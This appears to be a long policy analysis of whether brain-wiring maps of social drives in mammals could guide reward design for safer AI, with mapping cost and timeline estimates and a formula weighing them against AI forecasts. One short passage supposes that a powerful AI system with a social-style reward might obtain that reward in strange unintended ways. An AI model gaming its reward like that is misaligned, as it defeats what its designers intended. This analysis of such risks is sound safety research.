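Byrnes hopes neuroscientists will understand the brain's drives before they understand how its cortex learns, ideally long before. The argument is based on the two-part picture of the brain, in which people's wants begin with innate rewards and learning then attaches those rewards to things that played no part in human evolution.

Recent catalogs of brain cells give this some support. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), Fei Chen and Evan Macosko point out that the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neurons, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. They suggest that learning circuits grow by repeating a standard module, while steering circuits grow by adding specialized cell types. One would expect this if genes specify the wiring of innate drives, because a neuron needs distinctive molecules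 to find the right partner without learning. But the hypothalamus also regulates temperature, thirst and hormones, so much of the variety may have nothing to do with social motives.

Innate rewards are hard to infer from behavior. Someone who helps a stranger may feel sympathy, want praise or be trying to avoid guilt, and an adult's reasons also reflect decades of learning. An engineer who copied only the behavior might build the convincing sociopath that Marblestone and Payne warn about.

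Byrnes thinks wiring maps would help much more with steering circuits than with the cortex. The connections in a mature cortex are mostly the product of learning, so mapping them is like copying the weights of a trained neural network, which give only indirect evidence about the procedure that produced them. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of circuits with specific functions. Researchers have studied few of these closely, apart from those that matter for a disease, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity. A whole-brain map would include all of them at once, though people would still have to interpret it and run follow-up experiments.

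Finally, anyone who builds an AI system that learns the way the cortex does will have to give it some kind of reward. If developers work out the learning procedure first, they could have a very capable system without knowing how to make it compassionate. Byrnes thinks current research is heading that way. Neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms mostly study the cortex and other learning regions. When they study reward, they usually ask how it changes what an animal learns rather than how the brain calculates it.

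The reasoning is coherent, but it doesn't directly justify the choice of the five brains in the proposal. Byrnes worries that the innate drives behind human social behavior may differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's. If so, researchers could learn from a vole how mammal brains in general produce a drive to bond, but not how people come to care about fairness or strangers.

The bonds in these animals also come with aggression toward outsiders. Prairie voles that have bonded with a mate often attack other voles, and naked mole-rats attack members of other colonies. These animals are still useful for studying how drives work, but nobody should want to copy their motives into an AI system. The hard part would be choosing which features to keep, and researchers couldn't make that choice from a map alone.

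### How an innate circuit might recognize a friend

Marblestone explained a possible mechanism for human drives to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. The mechanism is Byrnes's answer to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's question of how genes can encode a desire for something as abstract as social status.

Suppose something small and dark skitters toward a person. An innate visual system in the midbrain detects it and triggers a flinch. Part of the amygdala learns to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex, improving a little with each flinch. The cortex already has a general concept of spiders, so the predictor soon responds to the word "spider" or to a room where spiders live. In this way, an innate detector that can recognize only a moving shape gives emotional weight to a concept.

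The same arrangement could start with crude signs of friendliness, such as a face or eye contact. Marblestone gives the example of being embarrassed about getting a famous scientist's theory wrong on a podcast. Podcasts are too recent for evolution to have built in a response to them, but the relevant neurons in the cortex could become linked to innate shame because they help predict it.

A wiring diagram could help test this theory. If the theory is right, the brain should have separate groups of predictor neurons for separate innate responses, each getting feedback from its own steering circuit. Researchers could look for that pattern without decoding any of the animal's memories. Marblestone also wants answers to simpler questions, such as how many kinds of dopamine signal there are, and whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual ones. He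 sees a connectome as a huge number of constraints on theories of the brain. Providing those constraints is a more modest and more believable aim than IFP's "biological blueprint for safe reward design".

He also wants more than the proposal covers. He told Patel that he would like maps of a whole mouse brain, several other mammals and the human steering circuits, and that real progress would take hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars. The $150 million plan leaves out the human map, which matters most if Byrnes is right about species differences.

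The broadest assessment of this kind of work is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues. They conclude that AI safety researchers have made too little use of neuroscience. The approaches they consider include inferring the brain's reward functions, training AI systems on recordings of brain activity, building simulated animals with realistic bodies, and using neuroscientists' methods to work out what the parts of an artificial network do. Several of these need recordings from living brains more than a wiring diagram, so neuroscience could turn out to be useful for AI safety without connectomes contributing much. Marblestone and Payne are among the roadmap's authors, so it is not an outside review of the five-brain proposal.

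### Whether wiring shows what a circuit does

Jain and Lichtman call a connectome "the foundational blueprint of brain function". Two fly studies from 2024 are the best evidence so far that researchers can infer brain function from a connectome.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the circuits flies use to see motion. They took the connections among 64 cell types from the connectome. Nobody had measured how quickly or strongly most of these cells respond, so the team treated those properties as 734 unknown numbers and used machine learning to adjust them until the network could detect motion in videos. Although they did not train the network on recordings from real flies, its simulated neurons behaved much like the real ones in 26 earlier studies.

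Shiu and colleagues used a simpler model to simulate more than 125,000 neurons, nearly the whole fly brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The connectome supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and software predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter, which determined whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that move the fly's mouthparts. This is the model that got 91% of 164 predictions right.

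Both methods would be harder to use on a mammal's drives. Lappalainen and colleagues knew what their circuit was for, so they could train their model to do the same task. Nobody knows what task to set for a circuit that might underlie compassion. Shiu and colleagues needed no task, but they studied fairly direct routes from a sense organ to a muscle, whereas bonding involves loops, hormones and states that can last for days.

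The fly's visual system is also unusually repetitive, with hundreds of copies of the same small circuit, so one value in a model can describe hundreds of cells. If Chen and Macosko are right, steering circuits instead have many specialized cell types with fewer copies of each, so a model would have more unknown values per neuron. In this respect, the hypothalamus may be closer to the worm, whose 302 neurons belong to more than 100 types.

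The comparison is discouraging because no one has produced a full working simulation of the worm, even with its complete wiring. Byrnes suspects that the worm is in some ways harder to simulate than a human brain, and one plausible reason is that so much depends on each of its cells. But that reason offers the least reassurance about the human brain's steering circuits.

In a theoretical study, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) trained an artificial "student" network to imitate the activity of a "teacher" network with the same connections. The properties of the student's neurons were unknown, as they would be for a real brain whose connectome had been mapped. In networks with loops, the wiring alone often did little to narrow down how the neurons would behave, but adding recordings from a small share of them could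 remove most of the uncertainty.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil et al., 2024) suggests something similar for real flies. Researchers would use light to activate neurons at random, measure the effects, and use the connectome as a first guess about which neurons influence which. Pospisil and colleagues have tested this only in simulations. Their analysis suggests that many small, largely independent circuits produce most of the activity in a fly's brain. If mammalian steering circuits are like that, researchers could study them one at a time.

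Unlike MICrONS, CBCI has no milestone for recording from the animals while they are alive. Adding even limited recordings from the hypothalamus would raise the cost of the five maps but might make them much easier to interpret.

### What molecular labels could restore

A map made with electron microscopes alone would leave out several things that matter for drives.

| Missing from a plain map | Why it matters | What could help |
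|---|---|---|
| strength of each synapse | some connections may have almost no effect | synapse size, receptor labels, recordings |
| neuropeptides and other modulators | they change hunger, fear and bonding, often away from synapses | labels for the chemicals and their receptors |
| electrical properties of each neuron | the same input can make one cell fire and not another | labels for ion channels |
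| learning history | experience may have produced part of the wiring | maps of several animals of different ages |

Light microscopy is better suited to reading labels, and Payne considers ion channel positions and cell types critical for realistic simulations. But the PRISM pilot read only about two labels per imaging round. At that rate, reading labels for 30 receptors across an entire brain would take roughly 15 more rounds, and mammals have more than 100 neuropeptides.

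As a shortcut, Payne suggests combining wiring maps with measurements of RNA. Researchers could identify a neuron's type from a few markers, then use an existing cell atlas to look up the other genes that type uses. This should work well for receptors that every cell of a type has, but less well for anything that changes with experience, such as the strength of particular synapses.

Marblestone told Patel that having a map with molecular labels is not the same as knowing synaptic strengths or being able to simulate the neurons. He suggests also recording activity in some brains and training a machine learning model to predict that activity from the map. This plan is sensible, but it adds another research project after the map is finished and before AI developers have anything they could use.

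### Emulating a whole brain

Connectomes might also help with AI safety through whole-brain emulation. An emulation of a person would have that person's values, or something close to them, so its designers would not have to specify a reward function. Some alignment researchers would therefore like emulations to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. Even an emulation too slow for practical work might be useful, because another AI system could study it to learn what people value.

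Byrnes likes the idea but doubts that emulation can come first. Researchers would have to know which biological details matter, and it is hard to see how they could know that without understanding how the brain learns. With that understanding, someone could, and probably would, build brain-like AI without copying anyone's brain. If human connectomes were finished by then, emulation might be only slightly behind, and a very secretive project might keep emulations the only brain-like AI for a few years. Byrnes adds that emulation could still take years longer, for example because memories might not convert cleanly to a form suited to computer chips.

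Cost is another problem. Marblestone multiplied a price of $10–30 million for a mouse brain by 1,000 to get $10–30 billion for a human brain. But a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, which would raise the cost to $24–72 billion, and no one has yet mapped a mouse brain for $10–30 million. Emulating a mouse or vole would be much cheaper, but the emulation would not have human values. Emulation therefore adds little to the case for the five-brain proposal, except insofar as the proposal is an early step toward a much larger project.

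### Applying animal circuits to language models

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which first learn by predicting text. They have no hypothalamus, and the inputs to a vole's bonding circuit, such as smell, touch and hormones, have no obvious equivalent in a chatbot. IFP says the maps would provide a template for "embedding pro-social circuits in frontier AI models", but its proposal gives no worked example of how developers would do this.

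Marblestone mainly replies that he suspects AI developers will eventually adopt methods closer to the brain's, in which a system builds a model of the world and plans ahead to obtain reward. Patel objected that researchers are already learning how AI systems work by inspecting them. Marblestone answered that they can do this with existing language models, but not with a brain-like system that nobody has built. He also said he doesn't strongly claim that AI has to move beyond language models. His argument is therefore best seen as a reason to prepare for the possibility that AI becomes more like the brain.

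Ideas from the brain might also apply to language models. Human feedback usually gives a model a single score for each answer, while a brain seems to produce many reward signals, each with its own learned predictor. Developers could already try training a language model with several separate signals, without copying any neurons. A map would therefore have to show something more, such as which signals a cooperative animal needs, how they compete, or when in development each one switches on.

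Even if researchers understand how a social drive works, it might not be safe in a more capable system. Innate social drives respond to cues such as faces and voices, and people can satisfy them with films or imaginary friends. A powerful AI system with the same kind of reward might find much stranger ways to obtain it. The circuits behind these drives evolved in animals with limited power over each other and have not been tested in more powerful agents.

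Byrnes worries about the opposite mistake, building a capable system with too few drives. Marblestone agrees that intelligence probably requires only a small part of the human steering circuits, perhaps curiosity and a few other drives. Language models are evidence for this, since they learned language without the social instincts that help children learn it. If capable systems don't need social drives, developers will have to add them deliberately, whatever kind of system they build. This is the strongest reason to think steering circuits could matter for language models too, but it doesn't show that a wiring diagram is the best way to learn what to add.

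### The risk of speeding up AI

The same maps could help people make AI more powerful. Payne's roadmap presents this as a benefit. It says a mouse connectome could provide "blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI systems", with abilities such as continual learning, and it mentions safety in the same sentence. Convergent Research lists brain-inspired AI and AI safety together as one of E11's targets. IFP says the maps could also help engineers design chips that use less energy.

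Byrnes has considered this objection and still supports connectomics, because he thinks wiring reveals little about how the cortex learns. Scientists have also already studied the structure of the cortex extensively, and that of the hypothalamus and brainstem much less. New maps should therefore help the study of drives more than the study of intelligence.

Marblestone told Patel that a connectome could help determine whether the cortex learns by something like backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, or by a different rule. He also thinks the training signals that evolution built into the brain may partly explain why people learn from so little data. If so, even a map of just the steering circuits could help developers build systems that learn faster.

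Supporters of the maps can't rely on Byrnes's answer to the safety objection while also promising AI companies better learning algorithms. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, the maps are relatively safe to publish, but E11's claims about powerful brain-inspired AI are too optimistic. The maps are more scientifically valuable, but also riskier, if Marblestone is right.

So far, the risk that brain maps will speed up AI capabilities looks small. MICrONS did little to improve machine learning, AI companies have made rapid progress without connectomes, and a map that takes years to interpret would add to their abilities slowly. But the safety benefits would be delayed too, and if brain maps rarely influence AI, that is also a reason to doubt the proposal.

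A funder who wanted to favor safety could fund mapping of the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. Researchers would lose some information about long-range inputs, but they would have much less tissue to image and proofread. CBCI would instead map a whole mouse brain before labeling its reward circuits.

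## Whether the results could arrive in time

Nobody has yet paid for a map of a whole mouse brain, so the proposed dates for one, which run from 2029 to 2040, all depend on funding. AI forecasters disagree even more widely about when AI will become capable enough for the design of its motives to matter most. Whether faster mapping would help depends on both sets of dates and on how long researchers would need to turn a map into something AI developers can use.

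### Projected dates for a mouse connectome

In the table, IFP's two years run from October 2027, the start of the next federal budget year that could plausibly include the money, and Schons's five years run from 2026.

| Who made the projection | Date for a mouse map | What it assumes | Stake in funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, five-brain proposal | about September 2029 | Congress pays, and barcoding already works at scale | seeks $150 million |
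| E11 Bio (Payne) | December 2029 | tissue volume and barcodes grow tenfold a year | seeks partners |
| Schons | about 2031 | barcodes, expanded tissue and AI proofreading work together; $100 million | argues for funding the field |
| NIH | 2033 | the second phase of BRAIN CONNECTS gets its money | needs money from Congress |
| Zetta AI | 2034 | others stain, cut and image a brain | sells reconstruction services |
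| Wellcome | 2033–2038, or 2040 at the latest | electron microscopes, much less manual proofreading | a funder, not an applicant |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | five years of imaging, with no start date | 40–50 electron microscopes | argue for funding the field |

The three earliest dates come from people who want others to fund this work, and the dates aren't independent of each other. Payne wrote E11's roadmap and co-wrote IFP's proposal, and Schons thanks Payne and Marblestone for their help. All three plans use barcodes and expanded tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe E11's version of this approach as unproven at scale.

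A forecast from people seeking funding can still be right, since the people developing a new method may know best what it can do. Wellcome also made its estimate before PATHFINDER removed most of the expected proofreading. But applicants have a reason to present the optimistic end of what they believe, and E11 is already behind its published schedule.

E11 has also counted its five years from two different starting points. Payne counted from December 2024, but Balwit reports that E11 expects to deliver a mouse connectome five years after its tools are complete. If E11 completed the tools in December 2027, the connectome would arrive in December 2032.

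Zanichelli and colleagues base their estimate of 40–50 microscopes on the Allen Institute's plan to image up to 10 cubic millimeters with two 91-beam machines in five years. Scaling that plan directly to 500 cubic millimeters would require about 100 machines, so they already assume each machine will work faster. If a funder had all 40–50 running by 2029, imaging would finish in 2034.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the State of Brain Emulation Report's short summary and list of projects for funders, forecasts that mapping a brain will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $70 million for a mouse. That would require a 100-fold drop in about five years, whereas the cost took almost 40 years to fall 165-fold, from about $16,500 per neuron for the 1986 worm map to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mouse neurons are also larger and harder to trace.

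In 2021, John Ngai of NIH cautiously estimated that the technology would need at least five years before scientists could start on a whole mouse brain (Simons Foundation, 2021). His forecast has held up well. More than five years later, the two large NIH centers are still working on 10 cubic millimeters each. The BRAIN Initiative's shrinking budget could delay them further.

The mid-2030s seem a reasonable guess for when a project funded soon would finish, with 2030 close to the best case. The date also depends on what counts as finished. IFP promises a fully segmented brain in the project's second year, but the segmented neurons may still need years of proofreading.

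### From a finished map to a tested training method

The translation lag has four stages. Researchers first search the map for circuits that might produce a drive, then check in living animals whether those circuits do what the wiring suggests. Someone then turns the result into a method for training AI systems, and finally developers test whether the method makes those systems safer. Brain-mapping projects offer some evidence about the first two stages and almost none about the last two.

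The fruit fly is the most encouraging case because tested findings followed its finished map within a year. The map took about five years to make, and Shiu and colleagues published their simulation, with its tested predictions, in the year it was finished. They also used the simulation to find that neurons called Ir94e inhibit feeding. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a companion study that used the same model to identify separate circuits for halting a walking fly in different situations.

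Fly researchers had unusual advantages, though: early access to the map, circuits they already knew well, and genetic tools for switching individual cell types on or off.

MICrONS took longer. Its main papers came out about four years after its data release, though this somewhat overstates the delay because some results had appeared earlier as preprints. But the researchers didn't need a new experiment to compare wiring with activity, because they already had recordings from the same mouse. They also built computer models from the data, which Princeton University described as a way to develop hypotheses that scientists could then check in a laboratory. Those hypotheses still needed testing when the papers came out.

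The worm shows how long the process can take. Biologists published its map in 1986, and the large experiment that measured how its neurons affect each other came out 37 years later, in 2023. Scientists first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, so 18 years is a fairer measure of the delay.

Checking a drive in a mouse would probably take longer than checking a fly's feeding circuit. Even advanced methods of controlling neurons with light reach only about 1 to 1.3 millimeters into the brain from outside. The hypothalamus lies deeper, at the base of the brain, so researchers usually have to implant an optical fiber. They have already used light to identify neurons involved in parental care and in aggression toward intruders, but each study typically covers one circuit or a few, and the hypothalamus and brainstem have hundreds.

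The other species in IFP's proposal could take even longer. Schons points out that techniques for recording from neurons don't transfer easily between species, partly because the necessary genetic tools don't exist for some animals. Researchers might find an interesting difference in a naked mole-rat's brain and then need years to develop a way to test it.

There is no good precedent for turning such a finding into an AI training method. MICrONS isn't one, because its improved algorithm came out before its large map. So the ranges below are rough judgments, and those in the last two rows are little better than guesses.

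| Stage | Closest evidence | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Find candidate circuits | a year or less for the fly, up to four for MICrONS | 1–4 years |
| Confirm them in living animals | studies of individual mouse circuits | 1–3 years |
| Turn them into a training method | none | 0.5–3 years |
| Test the method on AI systems | none | 0.5–2 years |

The total is 3 to 12 years. Stages could overlap, which would shorten it, but researchers might have to start again with a different circuit. A five-year lag is possible but fairly optimistic.

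AI could speed up some of this work, since searching a map for patterns and testing a training method are mostly computation. Schons expects much smaller gains in the laboratory, where chemistry and physics limit the speed and many steps have to happen in order. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that physical steps would set a minimum time even if AI made proofreading almost free. The lag might therefore shrink to two or three years, but it is unlikely to shrink to a few months while researchers still need to study living animals.

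### How much faster mapping improves the odds

Let F(t) be the probability that AI has reached the critical milestone by year t. If the map is finished in year S and the translation lag is L years, developers get a tested result in year S + L. The result arrives in time if AI has not reached the milestone by then, which has probability 1 − F(S + L).

Now suppose that a better organization finishes the map earlier, in year Q. The probability of being in time rises to 1 − F(Q + L). Subtracting one from the other gives the gain:

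**Gain = F(S + L) − F(Q + L)**

This is the probability that AI reaches the milestone after the faster project delivers its result but before the slower one would have. Otherwise the extra speed makes no difference to AI safety, because either both projects are too late or both are in time.

The formula leaves out the chance that the map fails, or that nobody learns anything useful from it. It also assumes that the mapping project doesn't change the pace of AI, which is probably close enough to true. The LessWrong post estimates that $100 million spent on brain emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

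Saving a year on the work that follows the map is worth as much as finishing the map a year sooner. Some of that later work, such as trying out several separate reward signals in training, could start now, so that developers know how to use a discovery about drives when it comes. This would cost much less than a large set of microscopes and might save as much time.

### A worked example

Suppose an FRO finishes the map in 2030 instead of 2040, and a tested result takes another five years. Developers would then have that result in 2035 instead of 2045. These illustrative dates favor the FRO. If IFP got its money in October 2027 and kept to its schedule, it would label the mouse's reward circuits by about September 2030, and 2040 is the latest date in Wellcome's range.

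The late forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. The milestone is an AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

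The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a median date of 2047.

The formula needs probabilities for 2035 and 2045, which the survey doesn't provide. Drawing straight lines from zero in 2026 to 25% in 2039, and from there to 50% in 2050, gives about 17% for 2035 and 39% for 2045. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the milestone comes this century reduces these to 14% and 31%, a gain of 17 percentage points. The same method, using only the superforecasters' median, gives them a gain of about 19 points.

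The early forecast, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, is for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. If that date is right, AI will reach the milestone before IFP's team could finish its first year of work.

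In a later 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The chance that the milestone has not yet been reached therefore halves between those dates, from 40% to 20%. If it keeps halving every five years, it will be 5% in 2045. Before Halstead's adjustments, the project's model gives 70% by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035.

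| Forecast | F(2035) | F(2045) | In time with a 2040 map | In time with a 2030 map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late: expert panel | 14% | 31% | 69% | 86% | 17 points |
| Early: Halstead | 80% | 95% | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Early: model alone | 90% | 99% | 1% | 10% | 9 points |

A ten-year speed-up raises the chance of the map being in time by no more than 17 percentage points in any of the three cases. The gains are similar, but for opposite reasons. The slow map would probably be in time anyway under the expert forecast, while the early forecasts would probably make even the fast map too late.

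For the early forecasts, the exact figure for 2045 matters little. Halstead's figure for 2035 is 80%, so a speed-up that delivers results in 2035 could gain at most the remaining 20 percentage points. Under the model, it could gain at most about 10.

Smaller speed-ups gain less. Finishing the map in 2033 instead of 2036 would add about 5 points under either Halstead's forecast or the expert panel's. A large speed-up can also add little if it comes too late. Under Halstead's forecast, finishing it in 2040 instead of 2050 would add only about 4 points.

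Researchers also have to learn something from the map that developers can use. If the chance of that were one in four, for illustration, the gains in the table would fall to about 2 to 4 points. That could still justify a $150 million project, but a funder would need to compare it with other ways of spending the money on AI safety.

The two groups forecast different milestones, so the table doesn't show how much they disagree about the same event. An Automated Coder could exist years before an AI system that outperforms most professionals in every desk job. The AI Futures Project also assumes that companies advance as fast as is technically possible.

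Some evidence suggests that the expert panel underestimates how fast AI will advance. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. This is only one measure, and success at software tasks may not carry over to every profession, but it is a reason to give the early forecasts substantial weight.

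However, forecasts can move in either direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks how individual forecasters have changed their estimates. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. A funder who began a ten-year mapping project based on one forecast might see that forecast change several times before the project finished.

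Schons began studying brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but has become less confident in this safety argument, citing the speed of AI development. The essay still supports brain emulation, mostly for its value to science and medicine.

### Mapping the hypothalamus first

The best way to save time may be to map less of the brain. The hypothalamus takes up a few percent of a mouse's brain, on the order of 10 cubic millimeters. Each large NIH center plans to map about that much tissue by August 2028. The brainstem is larger, but researchers could map it in pieces.

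Zanichelli and colleagues cite counts of about 52 million neurons in the mouse's cerebellum, 9 million in the neocortex and 7 million in the olfactory bulb, out of roughly 70 million in the whole brain. A team interested in drives could leave nearly all of the neurons in these three regions until later.

The cost would also be much lower. The State of Brain Emulation Report lists a 10-cubic-millimeter mouse project among those costing $10 million or more, and a first complete mouse connectome among those costing $100 million or more. If each map the size of a hypothalamus cost $10 million, IFP's $150 million could pay for 15 of them. Researchers could then compare several mice with several voles, instead of relying on a single vole.

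Work on larval zebrafish shows that a partial map can be enough to explain a circuit. Researchers reconstructed about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses from a piece of brainstem that makes up about 2.4% of the fish's brain. This piece contains a circuit that turns signals about eye movement into a steady eye position. They built a simple model of the circuit from the wiring, using earlier studies to help identify which neurotransmitters the neurons used.

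The team then compared the model with recordings from 20 other fish. Although its wiring came from a single animal, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as one would expect if innate circuits are similar across a species. But biologists already knew what the circuit was for, and holding the eyes still is much simpler than forming a bond.

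A partial map would still cut off long connections, some of which may be essential, such as those through which the cortex signals to a steering circuit that a friend is nearby. Researchers could reduce this problem by tracing the larger fibers in the Allen Institute's lower-resolution images of a whole hemisphere, then examining only the most relevant areas in full detail.

The formula can help a funder decide how incomplete a map to accept. Suppose a partial map is ready in 2030 and a whole map in 2035, each with a five-year lag. Under Halstead's forecast, the partial map has a 20% chance of being in time and the whole map has a 10% chance. The partial map is the better choice if it is more than half as likely as the whole map to lead to a useful result.

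Under the expert panel's forecast, the chances are 86% and 78%. The partial map would then have to be at least 91% as useful as the whole-brain map to be the better choice, a much harder standard. So a funder who expects advanced AI soon should strongly prefer a partial map, while one who expects it around 2050 has more reason to wait for the whole brain.

A funder can support both a map of the hypothalamus and a map of the whole brain. If researchers map the hypothalamus first, they can begin experiments on living animals while others image the rest of the brain. They may also learn which connections and molecular labels matter most, early enough to improve the larger project.

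### If AI development slows down

Governments or companies might deliberately slow the development of advanced AI. Under the early forecast, even a moderate delay would make brain mapping much more useful. If everything in Halstead's forecast happened five years later, the chance that a map finished in 2030 would arrive in time would rise from 20% to 40%, and its advantage over one finished in 2040 would double to 30 percentage points.

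Under the expert panel's forecast, the same delay would barely change the gain, which would stay at about 16 points. Supporters of brain mapping who expect advanced AI soon therefore have a particular reason to also support a slowdown.

A slowdown would help only if it lasted long enough, and six months would not be enough for a project that needs another eight years. Companies might also agree to pause only when their systems seemed close to becoming dangerous, which would be too late to start imaging a brain. A funder who wanted to be ready for a slowdown would therefore have to start beforehand and accept that it might never come.

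### Whether later AI systems could benefit

Results that arrive after a milestone might still be useful. Developers will keep training new systems after AI can replace a company's programmers, and each one is another opportunity to use what neuroscientists have learned. If the last good opportunity came two years after the Automated Coder, the gain under Halstead's forecast would rise from 15 points to about 20. Later systems could also benefit the most, if AI becomes more like the brain, as Marblestone suspects it will.

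The amount of time available is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a later milestone, AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In some of Halstead's simulations, this milestone arrives no more than two years after the Automated Coder, while in others it takes ten years or longer. By then, AI systems may also do much of the work of designing their successors, which could leave people with less influence over how those successors are trained.

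Advanced AI might also make an early map less valuable by helping researchers produce the same knowledge quickly. The LessWrong post estimates that if human-level AI arrived immediately, emulating a human brain would take at least six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more likely over a year, even with about $10 billion of equipment. Mapping a mouse's hypothalamus would be a far smaller job, although experiments on living animals would still take time.

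If that is right, a map made before advanced AI arrives might save only a year or so compared with one made afterward. Developers could probably wait that long in a gradual transition, but in a fast one they might make their most important decisions during that year, and already having the map would be a real advantage.
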